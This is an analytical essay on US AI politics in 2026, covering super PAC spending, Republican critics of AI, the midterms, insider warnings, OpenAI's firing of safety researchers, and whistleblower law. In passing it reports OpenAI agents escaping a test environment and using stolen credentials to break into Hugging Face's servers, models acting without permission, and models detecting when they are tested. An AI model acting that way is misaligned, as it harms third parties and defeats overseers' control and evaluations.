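| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI |
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to the affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action); its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
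| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |

*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, though Brockman had by then withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers. Public First launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it sounds, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

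By 6 November, groups favouring stronger rules had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for the industry's side, which favours light regulation, according to figures Gage takes from the news site Transformer. The larger total includes the Public First network and some populist groups that draw on unions and Democratic donors.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic contest in New York. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, all running in Republican primaries in safe Republican districts. The group had already claimed victories in Texas and North Carolina.

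Trump had endorsed both Flint and McGowan. By mid-June he had made 302 primary endorsements in 2026, and 98 percent of them had succeeded, according to Deseret News (2026), though many of those candidates would presumably have won anyway. Super PACs like to claim such wins, but they deserve little of the credit when they back a candidate Trump has endorsed.

The advertisements funded by AI super PACs often gave voters no reason to think about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", while another told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". A Republican who voted for Gober after seeing that advertisement was not giving an opinion on AI regulation.

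### The Utah primaries

The two networks put more than $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries, according to Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). By then, the state's Republicans were openly divided over AI. Deseret News' *Utah congressional debate exposes GOP fractures over Trump's national AI strategy* (2026) describes two Republican candidates for Congress disagreeing about it a week before the vote.

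Fiefia was running for the state senate, so that $1.3 million was not spent on his race. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during the campaign, and promised to keep working on AI if he won. Axios concluded from that night's primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

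That is a fair reading of his result, but it would be much harder to show that AI won him the seat. His opponent, Dan McCay, was one of several prominent Republicans who lost that night, according to KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee, Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature*. Another was Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate. KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reported that a proposed data centre in Box Elder County contributed to Adams's defeat and to those of two county commissioners. McCay may also have lost votes because of anger over the data centre, or because of a general wish to throw out incumbents.

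AI was probably not the only reason Fiefia won, because his margin was so large. He finished 19.5 points above half the vote, so AI could have decided the race only if about a fifth of the voters chose him because of it and would otherwise have chosen McCay. Inglis's defeat was also so large that climate was probably not its only cause.

On the same night, Representative Blake Moore won without opposing the Stratos data centre project, so voters were not simply rewarding opponents of the industry. His challenger, Karianne Lisonbee, had tried to make his position on the project a central issue. Moore talked about national security and said local people should have a say over water.

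The White House pressed Fiefia to drop his bill, but accounts of the race describe no effort by Trump to unseat him like those against Bill Cassidy and Thomas Massie, who lost their seats after crossing the president. Fiefia has shown that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and keep the support of primary voters when the president stays out of the race. It is unknown whether he could have survived a well-financed opponent with Trump's endorsement, though Trump's record in other primaries suggests it would have been difficult.

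### What the midterms add

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI featured in many campaigns, and both sides of the argument over regulation have claimed the results support them.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls AI a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. Its list of the concerns they raised covers job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not catastrophe. A Republican candidate could therefore have sounded hostile to AI all year without giving the kind of warning that Bannon signed.

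Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Two polls seem to conflict on this. Fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In another poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

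The two poll results are compatible, because the first poll let people choose only one issue and the second let them call any number of issues important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that even more voters called other issues important, including corruption and the cost of living. It seems that many voters cared about AI but very few voted on it alone. This is mildly reassuring for a Republican thinking of speaking out, since voters are unlikely to remove him over AI, though they are about as unlikely to keep him in office because of it.

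Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost when it published its analysis were AI boosters, but the article does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87 percent, boosters lost no more often than other Republicans. Republicans in competitive districts were also the most likely to lose to a Democratic wave, whatever they thought about AI.

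The super PACs' records have the same problem. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections that Gage counts, including a Senate race in South Carolina where the Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democrats won, but its Republicans lost, except for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. Since Republicans lost whether the industry or its opponents funded them, the simplest explanation is that it was a terrible year for Republicans.

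None of this measures how Republicans treat their own dissenters, because Democrats and independents also vote in a general election. But the midterms may change the consequences of dissent. Hashim expects the defeat to embolden Republicans to go against Trump and to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's super PACs. If he is right, a Republican who starts warning about AI in 2027 will take a smaller risk than Fiefia did in February 2026, and listeners will have less reason to infer that strong evidence prompted the warning.

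### "Doomer" and "funded by effective altruists"

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who warn about AI "doomers", meaning people who supposedly expect AI to destroy humanity. Like "convert", the label suggests that the person would sound the alarm whatever the evidence.

The label "doomer" fits some conservatives better than others. Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But a legislator could support everything in HB 286 while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, just as passengers who expect to land safely still want airlines to report near misses. Calling Fiefia a doomer does not answer his argument for incident reports.

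The second label, "funded by effective altruists," suggests that a conservative has been bought by the other side. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members and donors have made AI risk a priority. Two of its best-known donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud, gave heavily to Democratic causes.

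The accusers have evidence. Anthropic, which sells AI and would be subject to any new rules, gave $40 million to Public First Action. On 17 July 2026, that group announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The charge also comes from outside the industry's allies. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) includes Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz, in a small group of donors who gave over $180 million to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies.

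Paying conservative commentators to warn about AI can make such warnings less convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of conservative commentators would warn about AI if the danger were real and 2 percent would if it were not. A warning from one of them would then raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 20 to 56 percent. Now suppose that funding persuades another 10 percent of commentators to warn in either case, bringing the totals to 20 and 12 percent. The same warning would raise the estimate only to 29 percent. If the funding is disclosed, listeners can discount the paid commentators and still trust the rest.

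The best reply is that Greene, Hawley and Bannon all took up the subject before the project began in July 2026, so it cannot have been their reason. Hawley called for licensing in 2023, and Greene objected to the ban on state AI laws in June 2025, before either network existed. Bannon's programme had for years attacked attempts to merge people with machines.

The timing is a little less clear in Fiefia's case, because Public First already existed when he introduced HB 286. But he had been regulating technology companies since his first year in office, with a law that lets people move their data from one social media service to another, and by October 2025 he was helping to lead a national task force on state AI policy. The conservative project was announced only after he had won his primary. To support the charge, an accuser would need to show that Fiefia or his campaign received a payment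 and that his position followed it, and Anthropic's gift to a group that agrees with him shows neither.

Listeners can also check whether a speaker supports policies that would hurt the supposed funder. Bannon, for example, supports a prohibition on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic badly. Support for HB 286 is weaker evidence of independence. The bill's heaviest duties would have fallen on Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but a company that size can afford to write a safety plan and might benefit if smaller rivals had to write one too.

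"Partly funded by an AI company" also describes the money more accurately than "funded by effective altruists". The donors Gage lists for Public First are Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers. Some of them may well be effective altruists, but funding from a company with a commercial stake in the rules seems more worrying.

The people making the charge have funders too. Leading the Future's largest donors invest in AI or run an AI company. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, another group active in AI politics, include executives from Sacks's own investment firm. When an AI investor says that AI needs less regulation, his financial interest would be enough to explain why he says it. If money discredits Fiefia's side, it discredits both sides, and listeners have to judge the arguments on their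 merits.

### Who is still surprised

The experiments on Republican messengers by Zhou, Bolsen and colleagues, and Pink and colleagues were about climate change and vaccines. None of them varied the party of a person warning about AI, so any judgement about how surprising such a warning is in late 2026 has to rest on what each audience has already heard. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people Fiefia's argument for safety plans and telling half of them that he is a Democrat.

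Criticism of AI companies probably doesn't surprise Republican voters. They have heard it from Hawley and Bannon, and many saw their neighbours vote down a data centre. A conservative who warns about extinction may still surprise them, but surprise may matter less than knowing how many other Republicans agree. Fiefia's victory shows a privately worried Republican that others in the party either share the worry or don't much mind it. On Kuran's account, that could be enough to make people speak up if they had been waiting until they weren't alone.

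Democrats may be the most surprised when a Republican warns about AI. They know that Trump's White House fights state AI laws, and many probably assume that other Republicans agree with it. But Democrats also need the least persuading, as they did when Republican congressman Walter Jones turned against the Iraq War. A Republican's warning is useful to them mainly as proof that a bill could get votes from both parties.

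People who follow politics only loosely are perhaps the best audience conservative critics have left. Baum and Groeling found their clearest result for politicians who spoke against their own party among independents. Someone who knows only that Trump is friendly with the technology industry would not expect a Republican to demand safety plans from it. This surprise depends on the speaker being recognisably Republican, and few people outside Utah have heard of Fiefia. Bannon is so well known for attacking powerful institutions that people would learn little from one more attack.

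Republican officials and their staff know who has spoken and who paid for what, so they would learn nothing new from another warning by Hawley. A warning from Sacks, or from a congressman whom Leading the Future had helped elect, would get their attention because the speaker would be giving up allies and money to make it.

Even a very surprising warning from a conservative is limited as evidence by what he knows. A Republican who turned against the Iraq War might have heard things from soldiers or in briefings that his listeners had not, but a state legislator has no private information about whether advanced AI will escape human control. When he warns about it, listeners learn either that the public arguments persuaded someone with reasons to resist them, which is some evidence about the danger, or that he thinks his voters are worried, which is evidence about voters. After the 2026 midterms,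 it will be harder to tell which of these explains a Republican's warning.

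## AI company insiders who warn about AI

A researcher at an AI company, unlike a state legislator, may have seen things that nobody outside the company has. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had been viewed over 150 million times.

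Some insiders who warn about AI are agreeing with their employers. Anthropic's leaders have said for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a researcher there who says the same is repeating the company's view. He becomes a dissenter when he adds something its leaders would rather he not say publicly, as Coxon did when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

### What each kind of insider risks

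The cost of a warning depends largely on the speaker's position when he gives it.

| Speaker | Example | What a warning may cost | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Goodwill among officials, customers and investors | Rules that suit the company, and a reputation for candour |
| Current employee | Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team | The job, future shares and influence inside the company | More attention and money for the employee's own work |
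| Departing employee | Jacob Coxon | Salary, future shares and access to the company's models | Freedom to criticise, and perhaps a public platform |
| Former insider in academia or politics | Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Alex Bores, formerly of Palantir | Little from the old employer, but perhaps opposition from the industry | Attention, votes or campaign money |

A chief executive can choose when and how strongly to warn. Few people inside the company can punish him for it, but outsiders can still cause him trouble. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reported that the Republican senator Bernie Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

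Hubinger took a larger personal risk. He replied to Coxon's post in agreement and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to NDTV, he added that the risk from current models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best. But he said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one.

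The percentage was not very new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Fortune (2026) cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence because it undercuts Anthropic's presentation of itself as the careful company. Still, the head of an alignment team has some interest in convincing people that alignment needs more work.

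Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at the company for four months and would have had to stay for six before any of his shares became his to keep. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he was attacking OpenAI too.

He also gained a platform when Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of the biggest AI companies (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). He could hardly have expected so much fame, since another Anthropic researcher's resignation that February had attracted only about a million views. This weakens the cynical view that he traded four months' work for fame.

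Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He was in his seventies and famous, so he had little to fear from any employer. His warning still surprised people because he was saying that his own life's work might end in disaster.

### Leaving and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse: leaving it (*exit*) and trying to change it by complaining (*voice*). Somebody who leaves an AI company no longer has to worry about being fired, but also stops seeing unreleased models, internal test results and arguments between executives. AI changes so quickly that their knowledge may be out of date within months.

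Hirschman also noticed that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to complain. If worried researchers keep resigning from AI companies, those who remain will be less worried on average, so their silence should reassure outsiders less.

Insiders who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman drew on an account of officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them express their doubts as long as they remained part of the team, but came to expect the objections and so could discount them. A safety researcher who objects to every product launch may likewise lose his surprise value inside the company without ever speaking in public.

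Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, thought that raising concerns inside the company had stopped working. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's). He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

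One person's resignation can also make it easier for others to speak out. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account while keeping their jobs. Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

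Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage and an outcry on social media, OpenAI backed down and released its former employees from the agreements.

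Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, even though OpenAI gave way, because he did not know that it would. A listener should judge a sacrifice by what the speaker expected to lose when he decided. By that standard, Kokotajlo risked wealth he had already earned, while Coxon gave up shares he would have received only after working another two months.

Once people knew about the agreements, they could infer almost nothing from the silence of other former employees.

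In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to Newsday, four of the signers were anonymous current OpenAI employees, who evidently thought it was dangerous to give their names. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

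Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, gave OpenAI credit for changing its policy. But he said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages," according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

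OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not publicly detail what the researchers had shared.

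The researchers gave a different account. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that, according to Korbak, OpenAI attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a public letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

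Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because the information embarrassed the company. Finding out would require knowing what they shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI treated employees who were equally careless with harmless information. OpenAI has most of that evidence, and much of it may really be confidential.

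OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason he was fired rather than warned. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They add that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation.

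Several disputes of this kind make retaliation more plausible than a single dispute would, but they don't prove it in any particular case. Safety staff handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would break confidentiality rules more often even at a company that welcomed criticism.

Much like "traitor", the phrase "breach of trust" does little to help anyone decide whether to believe the three, because it doesn't answer their concerns about safety. Their statements since the dismissals deserve some extra caution, because people who have lost their jobs have a grievance and OpenAI can no longer fire them. Whatever they told METR while they still had jobs to lose is better evidence of what they believed.

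### What the law protects

Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen before July that a model was likely to break out of its test environment, and had told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, think it is unclear whether federal law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about dangers to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private companies mostly protect people who report specific kinds of lawbreaking.

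California went further with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects only what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It would probably not have protected Coxon if he had posted his warning and tried to keep his job, because he worked on pre-training and was addressing the public. The law does not protect disclosures to METR either.

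Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Its sponsors include Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and three Democrats, so protecting insiders is one AI policy on which Republicans can join Democrats without much risk. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law was broken. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor, or sue if the department did not act, and could win back the job along with double the lost pay. Employers could not use a contract to take these rights away.

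The bill has not advanced since its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, reported in September that the Senate had failed, in a 50–46 vote, to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor. A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contains a third set of protections. Any proposal that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

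Legal protection would make insiders' warnings more common, but also easier to doubt, because insiders would risk a little less by speaking. The protection is still worthwhile if it lets them share evidence such as test results, which listeners can judge directly without having to consider what the speaker risked to reveal it.

### Are the companies trying to capture their regulators?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Regulatory capture* is when an industry or company bends regulation to serve itself.

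Sacks has a reasonable argument. Safety rules require lawyers, reports and tests, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford but which could put a small one out of business. Anthropic had also been publishing its own safety policy since 2023, so it does not have to change under a law that makes every large developer publish one, but its rivals may. Anthropic's donations to political groups that support such rules add to the suspicion.

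Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas a company that wanted to crush small competitors would ask for rules that applied to those competitors. New York's RAISE Act also applies only to the largest companies. Anthropic also made an enemy of a White House adviser by taking this position, and any AI company would want that adviser's goodwill.

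One test of the charge is whether Anthropic has supported rules that would hurt it. SB 53 is poor evidence because it burdens the company so little. Limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic also supports, hold back its Chinese competitors. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, is better evidence. In August 2024, after legislators had weakened the bill partly at Anthropic's request, Amodei gave it lukewarm support, telling Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it.

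In September 2026, OpenAI also said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). National rules could cost OpenAI money, but could also save it some if they replaced a different set of rules in every state.

A binding limit on how fast companies may develop AI would be a much clearer sacrifice. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. But they signed as individuals, and asking for tools to slow development doesn't commit anyone to slowing it. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models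 had acted without permission. The pauses probably involved some sacrifice, although a company has good commercial reasons to investigate when its agents have broken into someone else's servers.

The charge of regulatory capture has some force against the companies' support for modest rules, but much less against employees. Coxon would gain nothing from a law that helped Anthropic, and accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was an unlikely way to get a law that helped OpenAI.

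### Are the warnings advertisements?

Another common charge is that companies warn about their products to make them sound impressive. A system that could end humanity must be very powerful, and an investor may focus more on the power than on the danger. Dramatic warnings can also attract ambitious recruits and make a company look more responsible than its rivals. Coxon evidently expected the accusation, because he wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt."

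Customers don't usually buy a product because its maker says it might kill them, and public fear already costs the industry money. Lichtenberg cites a 2026 poll in which 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. Opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. Most of this anger is about electricity and land, but a company that needs planning permission has little reason to make people fear extinction as well.

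That does not settle the matter, because investors and neighbours are different audiences, and a company might accept some public anger in return for a higher share price. The content of a warning can help show whether it is hype. "Our next model will be extraordinarily powerful" is useful to a salesman even when it comes with a warning, unlike "We don't have a plan for controlling it". Hype is therefore a better explanation for Amodei's general warnings than for Hubinger's reply.

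Coxon, by contrast, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If that is true, the companies are playing the danger down. But Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify the claim, and he did not name the executives.

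### Alex Bores and the accusation of being bought

The capture charge became an election issue in New York. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, had worked as a computer engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company. He says he quit during Trump's first term over the company's work on immigration enforcement. He gave up a job, but over a different issue, so his departure is little evidence of how dangerous advanced AI is.

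Bores's trouble with the industry began with the RAISE Act, which he sponsored in 2025. It makes the largest AI developers publish a yearly plan for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The sponsors wanted fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations but reduced the maximum to $3 million to match California's law (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). When Bores ran for an open seat in Congress, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation, set out to stop him.

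By mid-June 2026 it had spent $7.6 million against him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

Leading the Future then called Bores the only candidate who was bought and paid for, and his rivals repeated the charge. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

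Anthropic's money cannot explain why Bores took up AI safety, though it could influence what he does next. He sponsored the RAISE Act in 2025, and Leading the Future announced that November that it would target him. The following February, Anthropic gave $20 million to the side opposing Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, also said his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

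Leading the Future's attack on him helped bring in the money that the group then cited to discredit him. Larsen said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. A politician attacked by one part of an industry may need another part's help to survive, and that help then looks like the reason for the politician's views.

The primary on 23 June was a poor test of whether voters reward or punish such a candidate. Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act, and Carson said, "We win either way." The district was also among the most Democratic in the country, so a candidate who had angered Trump's donors could campaign on that. The spending may have had more effect on politicians elsewhere, who now know that sponsoring an AI safety law can draw $7 million in spending against them and that outside help may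 come with a damaging label.

### From Hinton to Coxon

By the time Coxon resigned, insiders had been warning about AI for more than three years. This is what each of the main warnings added:

| Date | Warning | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | A pioneer of the field now expected general AI much sooner than he had thought |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on the risk of extinction | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside leading scientists |
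| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | A leader of its safety research said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter | Staff said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | A member of its safeguards team said the world was "in peril" |
| July 2026 | Letter on pacing AI development | More than 1,100 employees, some very senior, asked for ways to slow down |
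| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | He described private fears among executives, and colleagues who stayed backed his general account |

The warnings in this list have added more new names than new facts. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's priorities from Leike's resignation. The 2024 letter publicised a barrier to speaking but gave few details about the dangers, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained at the time. That complaint is a little unfair, since the signatories' point was that they could not give details. The most widely shared part of Sharma's warning added little besides his name.

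Coxon gave inside observations as well as a general warning. He told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and worried instead that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Admitting that he had not seen this happen makes him more credible, but it also means his warning was mostly a forecast.

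Coxon's warning drew more attention than Leike's or Sharma's earlier ones, which suggests that surprise does not simply fade as warnings multiply. His post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's in its first two days. Reuters found that the political reaction was broader than after earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had championed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell".

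Lichtenberg's explanation is that the audience had changed. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, most Americans had turned against data centres, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He also suggests there may have been an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A post can start one by chance, if it reaches the right accounts at the right time. If so, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Hinton.

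The figures also count views rather than people, and they measure only attention. The polls Lichtenberg cites are about data centres, so they cannot show whether public trust in AI researchers has changed since 2023.

The loss of surprise is easier to see among people who had already heard such warnings. The Fortune reporter who counted 150 million views opened her article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their credibility. But for someone who had never heard of Leike or Sharma, Coxon may well have been the first insider to give such a warning. Surprise wears off separately for each listener, so a warning that is familiar in Washington can still surprise people almost everywhere else.

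Coxon's job may also have helped. Leike, Sharma and the colleagues who supported Coxon all worked on safety, and people expect safety researchers to worry, but Coxon helped make the models more capable. Fellow engineers who know the difference had more reason to be surprised by him than by another resignation from a safety team.

Future insiders will find it harder to surprise policymakers, because policymakers now expect some researchers to resign in alarm every few months. Insiders could still reveal something new with a document or a test result. But that would usually be sensitive information that companies forbid their staff to share, and California law protects employees only if they send it to the right office.
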